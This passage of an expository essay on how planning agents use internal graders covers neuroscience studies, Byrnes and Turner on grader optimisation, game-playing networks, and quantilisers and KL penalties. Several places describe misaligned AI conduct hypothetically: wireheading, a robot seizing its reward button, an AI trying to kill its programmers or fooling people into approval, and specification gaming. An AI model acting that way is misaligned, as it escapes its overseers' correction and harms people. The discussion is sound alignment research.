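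After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each block. They reported more awareness of the blocks that, according to the theory, they should include, and memory tests gave similar results. The researchers concluded that people optimally balance keeping a problem simple with planning well.

That conclusion gives some support to the view that planners are maximisers. The participants acted as if they were maximising the value of a simplified picture of the maze minus the effort of using it. The result concerns which simplification people end up with, not how they find it. Comparing all 128 simplifications to find the best one would take more effort than planning in the full maze, so people must have some shortcut.

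In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) investigated how people learn to rate their options. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds of a game in a brain scanner. In each round they first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to screen X 70% of the time and to screen Y 30% of the time, and the other had the opposite odds. They then chose between two options on that screen. Each option's chance of paying out drifted slowly during the game.

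Imagine that a player picks the symbol that usually leads to X, happens to land on Y, and wins. A player who relies on habit repeats whatever paid off, so he picks the same symbol again. A player who plans with a world model switches, because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to Y. The researchers modelled each player's rating of a symbol as a mixture:

rating = w × (rating from planning) + (1 − w) × (rating from habit)

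The median w was 0.39, so the typical player used both kinds of rating. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to unexpected rewards, also reflected both. This is consistent with Byrnes's proposal that different kinds of learning feed into one signal in the brain.

The estimate of 0.39 may be too low. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) found that players relied almost entirely on planning when the instructions explained the game better. It also showed that a player who plans with a mistaken idea of the rules can look like someone who relies partly on habit. The original result is therefore weaker evidence for habit than it seemed, although it still shows people using a world model.

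We can't tell from any of the three experiments what people want, because a player who wanted money and one who wanted the feeling of a good decision could make the same choices in all of them.

### Having a grader and wanting high grades

Byrnes separated these motives in a reply to Turner's second essay. He thought Turner had run together two situations:

- (A) A person has an internal grader, and does what it rates highly.
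- (B) A person thinks about how to get a high rating from that grader, and does whatever will achieve this.

In people, the grader is roughly valence. Byrnes considers (A) almost a tautology, since it basically means that people do what they feel motivated to do. He doubts that anyone could look into their own mind and imagine it being false. But (B) describes hedonists, who want their own thoughts to have very positive valence, rather than people in general.

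He explained the difference by comparing the world model to a map, where the agent's goals have to be somewhere on the map. They may be in the part that represents ordinary things, such as diamonds, or in the small part that represents the agent's own grader giving a high score. The agent has a grader in both cases, but only the second is a case of (B).

Turner at first told Byrnes that he deeply disagreed that people choose plans by optimising for a grader's output. He argued that, as a matter of physical fact, the brain contains no test that would reject every adversarial plan. He expected that searching all possible plans for the one a person's values rated highest would produce garbage, such as a plan in which the person lies twitching on the floor. This objection applies to brute-force search with a human grader, which Byrnes wasn't proposing.

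Turner kept expecting to disagree with Byrnes's account of (A) and (B), but never really did. He was not asking designers to keep (A) out of an AI's mind.

In a comment on Turner's third essay, Byrnes also argued that a good grader shares some of the advantages Turner claimed for shards. Turner had argued that a liking for candy can lose a few of its thousands of rules and still work. Byrnes answered that the same is true of a grader that compares each plan with a billion patterns and averages the results. He thought Turner was really arguing against graders that are simple, never updated, and faced with an enormous number of strange plans. After further discussion, Turner blamed the apparent dispute on his own unclear writing and pointed to his note restricting "grader optimisation" to agents that mainly or only want high ratings.

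The two accounts of the mind are also more alike than their terms suggest. If several shards push for or against an option and their effects add up, the total works much like valence. The brain can therefore be a planner with an internal grader even if Turner is right that people neither search all plans nor want high ratings.

### Why a grader might become a goal

An agent of type (A) could become type (B) by learning. Reward raises the value of whatever the agent was thinking about just before the reward arrived. For the child, that might be candy one day and a friend's smile another. The activity of the agent's own reward circuits precedes reward more reliably than either, and a powerful learner that understands its own workings can discover this. If the learner credits that activity for the reward, it will start to want the activity for its own sake.

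Byrnes takes this seriously but doesn't think it is inevitable. Like Turner, he points out that an agent judges a plan by the values it has now. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall, and comes to want the button pressed. It knows that shorting the wire behind the wall would also produce the reward, but that would ruin the thing it now values most. Similarly, many people understand why cocaine is addictive and don't want to try it.

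A commenter found this "awfully delicate" because designers would have to stop the robot at just the right level. A very simple robot would be happy with a video of someone pressing the button, a smarter one would want the actual button, and one slightly smarter still might become interested in the wire. Byrnes replied that the video isn't a problem for an agent that keeps learning, because no reward follows and the agent realises the video isn't the real thing.

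That answer doesn't apply to the wire, because shorting it does bring a reward. If the robot ever tried it, even by accident, learning would strengthen the habit instead of correcting it. Byrnes accepts that an agent can fall into this trap, and argues only that understanding the trap doesn't make an agent fall into it.

The discussion also considered what a mathematician would accept in place of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Byrnes guesses that she is driven by curiosity and a wish for admiration. A pill that gave her a false memory of the proof would satisfy neither, so she would refuse it. She would also refuse a pill that produced the same good feeling directly, because that is too much like cocaine. But she might well accept a promise that she would solve some other important problem and impress the people she looks up to. If Byrnes is right, the mathematician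 is willing to get her rewards by a different route, but she still wants the real events that normally bring them.

Avoiding (B) doesn't make an agent safe. The robot that wants its button pressed would probably take control of the button if it could, and people might try to stop it. Byrnes says that neither he nor anyone else has a plan for a reward function that would keep a superintelligent learner from trying to kill its programmers and users.

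### Caring about how things happen

Wanting real things can still make an agent ruthless, depending on what kind of preferences it has. In *Consequentialism and Corrigibility* (2021), Byrnes distinguished preferences about future states of the world from all other preferences. Suppose Anna could get her Saturday with her brother by lying to him about being ill, and he would never find out. She has almost no reason not to lie if she cares only about the state of the world on Sunday, but if she also cares about being honest with him, she has a reason to reject the plan even though the lie would go undetected.

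Suppose the world passes through states s₀ to sₙ as an agent takes actions a₁ to aₙ. A utility function that covers only future states can be written U(sₙ), and one that also covers how things happen can be written U(s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ). An agent can maximise the expected value of either, so someone who knows only that an agent maximises expected utility can't tell whether it would lie, steal or seize power to get a result.

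Byrnes thought that a powerful AI would need some preferences about the future, since it could hardly invent new technology without steering towards a distant result. But he saw no reason why it couldn't also have preferences about other things. His rough suggestion was an AI that also wants people to remain in control, and that judges its plans partly by whether they fit that idea. He didn't claim to know how to build one.

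Valence explains how a brain could have both kinds of preference, because it applies to the whole thought. The thought "I'd be lying to him" can make Anna's plan unattractive right away, without her predicting any harm. This doesn't explain why such thoughts feel bad to her.

### Approval reward

Byrnes expects future AI systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly. He admitted that this view makes it awkward to explain why people don't plan ruthlessly all the time, if doing so is so natural for intelligent agents. He found the existing explanations unsatisfying, including shard theory and the idea that people aren't smart or reflective enough, and proposed his own in December 2025.

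His own explanation is an innate drive he calls approval reward. Suppose you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. If she seems pleased, circuits in your hypothalamus reward you, and if she seems upset, they do the opposite. You come to want her to like you and what you do. The same circuits then respond when Zoe isn't there and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suspects this happens thousands of times a day. The drive would explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

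Most artificial reinforcement learners get rewards that depend on their actions and the results. Approval reward also depends on the person's thoughts, because the brain's reward circuits respond to them. Byrnes expects that a robot whose trainer secretly rewards it for following rules would learn to want someone to notice when it does, and would feel no pride.

The drive also changes how people make long-term plans. Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car already finds saving pleasant overall, even though she seems to be accepting something unpleasant now for a benefit later. His reason is that she is proud of saving and tells her friends about her progress, or imagines telling them. He gives the same explanation for an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years. On this account, pride could help a planner get through an unpleasant step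 that might otherwise make her drop the plan, as the players in the maze dropped theirs.

Byrnes also uses approval reward to explain how people feel about their own desires. An agent that only wants to cure cancer will also want to keep that goal, since it would be less likely to find a cure without it. But people are often content for their goals to change. Byrnes thinks this is because they mostly endorse desires that would impress their friends and idols, who may admire someone for growing or changing her mind.

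The circuits are hypothetical, and Byrnes says he hasn't worked out all the details. One reader complained that a concept broad enough to cover saving for a car can cover almost anything, and couldn't see what it predicts that a rival theory wouldn't. Another pointed out that people are often callous towards distant strangers. Byrnes could reply that most people care less about the approval of distant strangers, but that reply would make the theory even harder to refute.

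If approval reward is what usually makes the early steps of a long plan feel worthwhile, people with little of it should find long plans harder to stick to. Sociopaths might provide a test, since Byrnes thinks they largely lack approval reward. He also thinks they can be more like ruthless planners in certain ways. But a commenter remarked that sociopaths tend to be lazy and impulsive, which fits the prediction better than it fits the idea of a ruthless planner.

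According to Byrnes, approval reward wouldn't appear automatically in an AI that learned entirely by reinforcement. Programmers would have to put it into the reward function, and they don't know how. He isn't sure it would be safe even if they managed to, because an AI might find ways to fool people into approving of it.

### A machine with built-in costs

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a machine with many of the same parts. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes an agent with a world model, an actor that proposes actions, and a cost module that measures how uncomfortable the agent would be in a given state. Part of the cost is built in, like pain or hunger, and can't change. The rest comes from a trainable critic that learns to predict future built-in costs.

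The agent can react without planning, but when it plans, it looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σ(t) [built-in cost of sₜ + critic's cost of sₜ]

where sₜ is the state that the world model predicts at step t. The agent carries out the start of the best sequence it has found, looks at what has happened, and plans again.

The built-in costs correspond to Byrnes's innate circuits, and the critic to his learned assessors. The two accounts differ mainly in the search: the child in Byrnes's example considers one thought and acts on it if it seems good enough, whereas LeCun's actor keeps adjusting a whole sequence of actions to lower its predicted cost. One method LeCun suggests is to follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each action would affect the cost. Researchers routinely use the same technique to find inputs that fool neural networks.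 LeCun's agent needn't search every plan, but its search could still lead it towards mistakes in the world model and the critic.

LeCun hopes that suitable built-in costs will keep such machines under control and friendly to people. In 2023 Byrnes objected that this leaves the hardest problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write costs that do this. For instance, if the cost fell whenever the machine's cameras detected smiling faces, the machine would have a reason to produce smiles by any means available. The objection applies even if the machine never pursues a low cost for its own sake, since pursuing real smiles can be dangerous too.

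LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to pursue this programme at a new company, AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Part of the design had already worked in tests. Assran and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a world model on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robots. They gave the system a picture of the result they wanted and control of robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. The system tried out sequences of movements in its world model and chose those it predicted would bring the scene closest to the picture. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. The cost in these tests was just the distance between the predicted scene and the picture, so they didn't involve the kind of built-in costs that worried Byrnes.

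## Game-playing programs that plan

Researchers can run a game-playing program on a computer, which nobody can yet do with Byrnes's model of the brain. They can record every number the program computes and change some of them to see what happens. Some of these programs plan with a search procedure that their designers wrote, while others learned to look ahead without one.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

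DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), it started with no knowledge of the games except their rules. It has one neural network with two outputs, which people often describe as two networks, a policy network and a value network. The policy network gives each possible move a probability, called its prior. The value network estimates the expected result of the game from a given position, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

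Before each move, AlphaZero runs a tree search made up of many simulations. In each simulation, it follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The value network rates that position, and the program uses the rating to update the average value of every move in that line.

A formula called PUCT determines which moves a simulation follows. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, give the version used by MuZero, AlphaZero's successor:

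next move = argmax [Q(a) + P(a) × C × √N / (1 + N(a))], for a in the legal moves

Q(a) is the average value of move a so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(a) is its prior from the policy network. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position. C equals 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652), so it starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that have a high prior but that the search has rarely tried.

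Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves:

| Move | Prior | Times tried | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 75 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.399 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The next simulation follows B. Move A has a higher average, but the search has already tried it three times as often. Move C has an assigned value of zero until the search tries it, and its tiny prior gives it almost no bonus. If the averages for A and B stayed the same, the search would need about 50,000 simulations before it tried C once. AlphaZero ran 800 per move during training, so it could easily miss a very strong move to which its policy network gave a tiny prior. To reduce this risk, the training procedure adds random noise to the priors in the current position.

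In matches, AlphaZero plays the move its search has tried most often, even if another move has a higher average value. This makes it less likely to choose a move whose high average comes from only a few tries.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. It still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. In the minute allowed for each move, AlphaZero could examine about 4.8 million positions, but if every position offered 30 legal moves, the next ten moves could be played in about 590 trillion ways. Stockfish couldn't examine all of these sequences either, and used rules and shortcuts, many handwritten, to skip most of them.

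AlphaZero is the clearest real example so far of a planner whose method is to maximise expected utility. Its designers wrote a procedure that estimates the expected results of moves and favours those with high estimates. But the procedure examines only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, and the policy network largely determines which ones.

AlphaZero's search may also limit the optimiser's curse by averaging the ratings of many positions. Silver and colleagues suggest that the value network's errors therefore tend to cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out if the network made the same error in rating every position in a line. Stockfish's search instead follows the best-rated move for each side, so a single large error can determine the rating of a whole line.

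### Where MuZero's planning helps

AlphaZero has the rules of its games built in, whereas MuZero learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own policy. To find out how much MuZero gains from planning, Hamrick and colleagues removed planning from different parts of the system and tested the variants on eight tasks. These included a small version of Go, the puzzle game Sokoban, three video games and the control of some simulated bodies. They scored each variant on a scale from 0%, for a network with random settings, to 100%, for the full program.

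| When MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Never (it looked only one step ahead while learning) | 46.7% |
| To work out what its policy network should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose its actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training, but not afterwards | 90.3% |
| For both purposes during training, and to choose actions afterwards | 100% |

Most of the gain came from planning during training. The search found better moves, the policy network learned to suggest them, and the finished program could do well without searching. Only Go and a double-pendulum balancing task benefited strongly from search after training. Looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban.

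Planning for longer sometimes made MuZero worse. When the researchers let trained programs run up to 625 simulations per move, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the normal program's. They suspected that errors in MuZero's model built up over longer predictions.

In another test, they replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search that ignored the policy network. It tried every action in turn and picked the one with the highest rating, and the program's performance collapsed. This happened even with a perfect simulator of the game, so errors in the world model weren't the cause. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, choosing the highest-rated action worked much worse than following the policy network without any search.

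The researchers attribute this failure to the value network's larger errors on actions that the policy network would rarely choose. A search that considers those actions on equal terms with the others is likely to pick one that the value network has overrated. Turner predicted this kind of failure for argmax over all plans, and here it occurred with only a few options. The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search among moves that the value network evaluates more accurately.

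### Looking ahead without a search

Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design and normally uses tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the search. The network alone still plays very well, with a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could do this by recognising patterns on the current board, or it could have learned to work out future moves.

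The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a smaller version of it didn't. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. A network that looks ahead would need to represent the rook's move before choosing the knight's. Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so the researchers looked for the rook's move in the numbers for h4.

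The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board, then copied the numbers it computed for one square into a run on the original board. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the future move would land, the log odds of the right move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the immediate move would land, the most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

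They then found a component that often passes information from the future move's square back to the immediate move's square. It has 4,096 numbers that control how much information flows between each pair of squares. Setting the relevant number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The probe identified the future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random settings.

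These experiments are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions. They don't show whether it compares different lines of play, because the researchers didn't test that. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that Leela considers several lines and uses information from up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

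Looking ahead doesn't always determine Leela's choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer of the network would choose if it were the last. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer found the winning move but the final output was a different move. The network had represented the future moves much as it does in puzzles it solves. In 97% of these puzzles, its value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose.

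The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, but the network's later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers weakened the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved. A preference that is sensible in most games had overridden both the network's look-ahead and its rating. With enough tree search, the full program still finds the right moves.

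### Plans inside Sokoban networks

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied small networks that learned the game through reward, without a built-in search or world model. Each network performs several rounds of computation before every move and carries information over to the next move.

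In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as a planner, such a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

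The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one level, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also steer the player by changing the plan inside the network.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on harder levels. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the network's internal numbers to represent a different push, the network made that push 49% of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have got a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 83% of the time.

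The network's plans also improved when it had more time to compute. Six extra rounds of computation at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without them, the player sometimes walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo. The plan changed 60% faster than usual during this circling. The researchers concluded that training had encouraged the circling because it gave the network more time to compute.

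They found no sign that the network rates several complete plans and picks the best. A probe for the value of each plan failed. They had low confidence in this negative result because the network might use a rating they hadn't thought to look for.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in path channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. For example, a high number for a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%.

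The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks the first few steps next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend each route by a square at a time, and prefer straight lines to turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps.
4. Where routes conflict, each suppresses the others and the strongest survives.

The researchers tested this account by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. A network trained only on 10 × 10 boards could then solve a 40 × 40 level.

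These networks are the closest real match so far to value-child, who found a plan by working on a problem, without scoring a list of alternatives. But the strength of a route is a crude rating, since stronger routes win. Sokoban also requires less comparison than most planning, because any plan that puts all the boxes on targets solves the level. A network that had to choose between several acceptable results might need something more like a grader.

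### Cheese or the top right-hand corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was in the top right of the maze, so the network could earn reward by steering the mouse towards either the cheese or that area.

Some of the network's channels track the position of the cheese. The researchers recorded these channels in one maze and copied their numbers into a run on a second maze. When the cheese in the first maze was in the bottom right, the mouse in the second usually went to the top right, so these channels alone did not determine its destination.

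This fits shard theory's claim that an agent's values are learned influences that depend on context. One influence pulls the agent towards the cheese and another towards the place where the cheese used to be, and the situation affects which one it follows. Leela's preference for safe play is similar, since it determines the move in some positions even when the network's look-ahead and value output favour another.

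Neither result rules out a single utility function. In the maze, a function that rewarded both cheese and nearness to the top right could produce the same behaviour. The copied numbers also put the maze network in a state it may never have been in before, with the cheese visible in one place but internally recorded in another. Its response might be a fallback that is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary mazes. The evidence from Leela is stronger on this point, because its network overrode the winning move in real puzzles before anyone changed its internal numbers. However, a preference for safe chess moves is very different from a value such as friendship.

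### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo plays Go far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it combines tree search with a neural network that rates positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They aren't good at Go, but they win by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts can learn to do the same without a computer's help.

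*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but attacks could still succeed when it examined 10 million positions per move. The same attack worked on two other Go programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. A separate group at DeepMind exploited its own copy of AlphaZero.

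Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained on games against the attackers as a defence. Learning to resist known examples of an attack doesn't necessarily correct the weakness that makes the attack possible.

The attacks support part of Turner's argument. A learned grader can guide superhuman play and still be badly wrong about positions that someone can find and reach. A Go program also has to withstand opponents, so its designers had strong reason to remove such weaknesses.

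However, an opponent found these errors, and KataGo's own search didn't. KataGo loses out when it misjudges a position, but its opponent benefits, just as a grader optimiser benefits from its grader's mistakes. The result is therefore stronger evidence about agents that try to exploit a grader than about agents that only plan with one.

A planner can still be misled by its own search, even without an opponent. In Sokoban, MuZero chose overrated actions when its search ignored the policy network. A plausible explanation for both this case and the Go case is that the policy network normally keeps play in familiar positions, where the ratings are fairly reliable. Breadth-first search removes that protection, and a Go opponent can get around it because the opponent chooses half the moves. A planner in the real world would face the first risk if it looked for unusual plans, and the second if it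 dealt with people who wanted to deceive it.

### What a general agent must contain

The Sokoban networks developed part of a world model although nobody built one in. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that sufficiently general and capable agents can't avoid learning one. Their theorem makes assumptions about both the environment and the agent:

- The agent can observe the full state of its environment. What happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action, with probabilities that never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
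- The agent can take on many different goals, including goals with a long series of steps. For every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is close to the best possible.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment. The model must be more accurate if the agent succeeds more reliably or can handle longer goals.

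An agent's choices can reveal its predictions. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a biased coin will land heads more than 60 times in 100 tosses. If it bets on more than 60 but bets against more than 70, it is acting as if the chance of heads is between about 60% and 70%. Trying other thresholds would narrow this range. A bet on a single toss would reveal only whether the agent treats heads as more likely than tails, which is why the theorem needs goals with many steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything.

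The theorem doesn't cover a program with just one goal, such as winning at chess. It also doesn't specify how an agent uses its world model. The agent might search through plans, as AlphaZero does, or extend a single route, as the Sokoban networks seem to.

The theorem also leaves open what the agent wants. If achieving a goal has utility one and failing has utility zero, an agent that almost always succeeds is close to maximising expected utility for that goal. But the theorem assumes this success instead of deriving it from the agent's ability to plan. Someone else also supplies the goals, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has its own utility function for choosing between them.

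## Agents built to optimise less

The agents in that theorem come close to maximising, but some researchers have designed agents to optimise less. Most of these agents still use the grader's ratings, but in ways that make them less likely to act on its worst mistakes.

### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan rated above some threshold. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people often settle for an option that is good enough. With a threshold of 6, Anna could choose the coastal walk (6.4) or lunch at home (7.0), but not the film (5.4).

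This definition leaves open which acceptable plan the agent takes. If it takes the first one it finds, its behaviour depends heavily on where its candidate plans come from. A badly overrated plan also passes the threshold as easily as an excellent one. And the agent might decide that the surest way to get an acceptable result is to build a maximiser.

### Sampling from the top

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more careful version in *Quantilizers* (2016). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains in announcing it, a quantiliser picks a random action from the top few per cent of some distribution, sorted by expected utility. For plans, the procedure is:

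1. Start with a base distribution, D, which gives each plan a probability. For example, D(p) could be the chance that a person would carry out plan p.
2. Rate the plans by expected utility.
3. Keep the highest-rated plans that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

The quantiliser picks a plan p above the cut-off with probability D(p)/q and never picks one below it. A plan exactly at the cut-off may get a probability in between. So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D.

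The limit on harm follows directly. Let H(p) be the harm from plan p that the utility function fails to count, and suppose that it is never negative. Then:

expected harm = Σ(p) Q(p) × H(p) ≤ Σ(p) [D(p)/q] × H(p) = (1/q) × expected harm under D

Suppose one plan in 100,000 is disastrous, all plans are equally likely under D, and q is 1%. The quantiliser draws from the best-rated 1,000 plans in every 100,000. If the disastrous plan is among them, the risk is one in 1,000, and otherwise it is zero. A maximiser would certainly carry out the disastrous plan if it had the highest rating. The quantiliser's risk stays within this limit even if nobody knows which plan is disastrous or why the grader overrated it.

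The quantiliser uses expected utility to narrow down the possible plans, then picks one of the remaining plans at random. It therefore plans with a utility function but doesn't maximise it.

The size of q matters a great deal. Suppose the plans that the earlier grader overrates by 100, one in a million, each have a true value of −50. For all other plans, true values and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. There are very many plans, all equally likely under D.

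| q | Chance of picking a harmful, overrated plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 2.3 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 | −2.1 |
| 0.0001% | certain | −50 |

Choosing more strictly helps at first but eventually becomes disastrous. The best q depends on how common and how harmful the bad plans are, so the designer still needs a rough idea of both.

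### When the guarantee applies

The bound holds only if the utility function counts every benefit. Suppose 99% of plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99. These cancel out, so the base distribution looks harmless on average. But if the harmful plans also have the highest ratings, a quantiliser with q at 1% will always pick one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization gives the best guarantee if there is a limit to how much a plan can exceed its rating. If there is only a limit to how far it can fall short, either copying the demonstrations or maximising gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only copying has a guarantee. These results assume that the people who provide the demonstrations mostly avoid the harms they forgot to mention. *When to use quantilization*,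 a forum post from the same year, defends that assumption by arguing that these people shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

Carey also tested the method on three video games, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. In one game, the program had to make a one-legged robot hop, but its explicit reward was for leaning forward. A program trained to maximise this reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three games. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 1%. In the other two, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of these was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs had to learn the top attempts from examples, which introduced errors.

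### Soft argmax and a wider target

Another way to weaken argmax is to make highly rated plans more likely without always taking the best. Soft argmax does this with the same kind of formula as the one for competing shards, but it divides each plan's rating by a number called the temperature, T:

P(p) = exp(G(p)/T) / Σ(b) exp(G(b)/T)

where G is the grader and the sum runs over every plan b under comparison. At a temperature of 0.1, Anna would choose lunch 99.8% of the time. At a temperature of 1, she would choose lunch 57% of the time, the walk 31% and the film 12%. At 10, the three would be almost equally likely.

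Unlike a quantiliser, soft argmax depends on how far apart the ratings are, so it is less safe when a rating is wildly wrong. In the example with one harmful plan in a million, the harmful plans have ratings of about 50. At a temperature of 1, each is so much more likely to be picked than an ordinary plan that an agent sampling from the whole plan space would almost certainly pick a harmful one.

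Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, argued in January 2023 that softer optimisation widens the range of acceptable value specifications. A maximiser's utility function has to be right about every plan that could rank first, whereas a quantiliser's can be badly wrong about one plan in a million and still be useful, as the table shows. Gillen thought this would let designers specify a single task, such as running an experiment, without writing down everything people care about.

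He proposed to calculate how strongly the agent should optimise. The agent has a range of guesses about the true utility function and a bound on their average error for ordinary plans. It chooses the distribution over plans that has the best worst-case expected result across all the utility functions the bound allows. As the agent's knowledge of the utility function improves, it optimises harder. With a simple bound on average error, the agent is exactly a quantiliser. With Gillen's bound, it sometimes also avoids the highest-rated plans if their ratings are too uncertain.

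Gillen took "grader optimiser" to mean an agent that comes close to argmax, until Turner corrected him. An agent could use soft optimisation and still want only high ratings.

### Why a penalty can fail

Developers of language models often limit optimisation with a penalty. They train the model to maximise:

average rating − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the size of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty, and an example shows how.

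Suppose that, for large x, the original model has a 1 in x³ chance of giving an answer rated above x. Changing it to give answers rated above 1,000 in 1% of cases, while leaving its other behaviour alone, adds about 10 or more to the average rating, but the divergence is only about 0.15. Giving answers rated above a million once in 100,000 cases instead also adds about 10 or more, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The average rating can therefore rise without limit while the divergence stays close to zero. Nearly all of those extreme ratings are error, and the model is no more useful than before. If ratings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the first change would have a divergence of about 5,000, and the penalty would prevent it.

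The divergence is an average, so a huge change in the probability of a rare behaviour adds little to it. In the first case, the extreme answers became ten million times as likely. A quantiliser with q at 1% cannot make any answer more than 100 times as likely, so its limit is stronger here.

A quantiliser's q can still be too small. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random from all options rated above a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavy tails, the expected true value falls back to that of a random option as q shrinks and the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently light tails, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

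The theorem about penalties proves that useless, highly rated models exist, but not that training will find them. Capping the ratings would rule them out, though a cap can cause other problems. A trading program with capped rewards, for instance, would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Tests on language models

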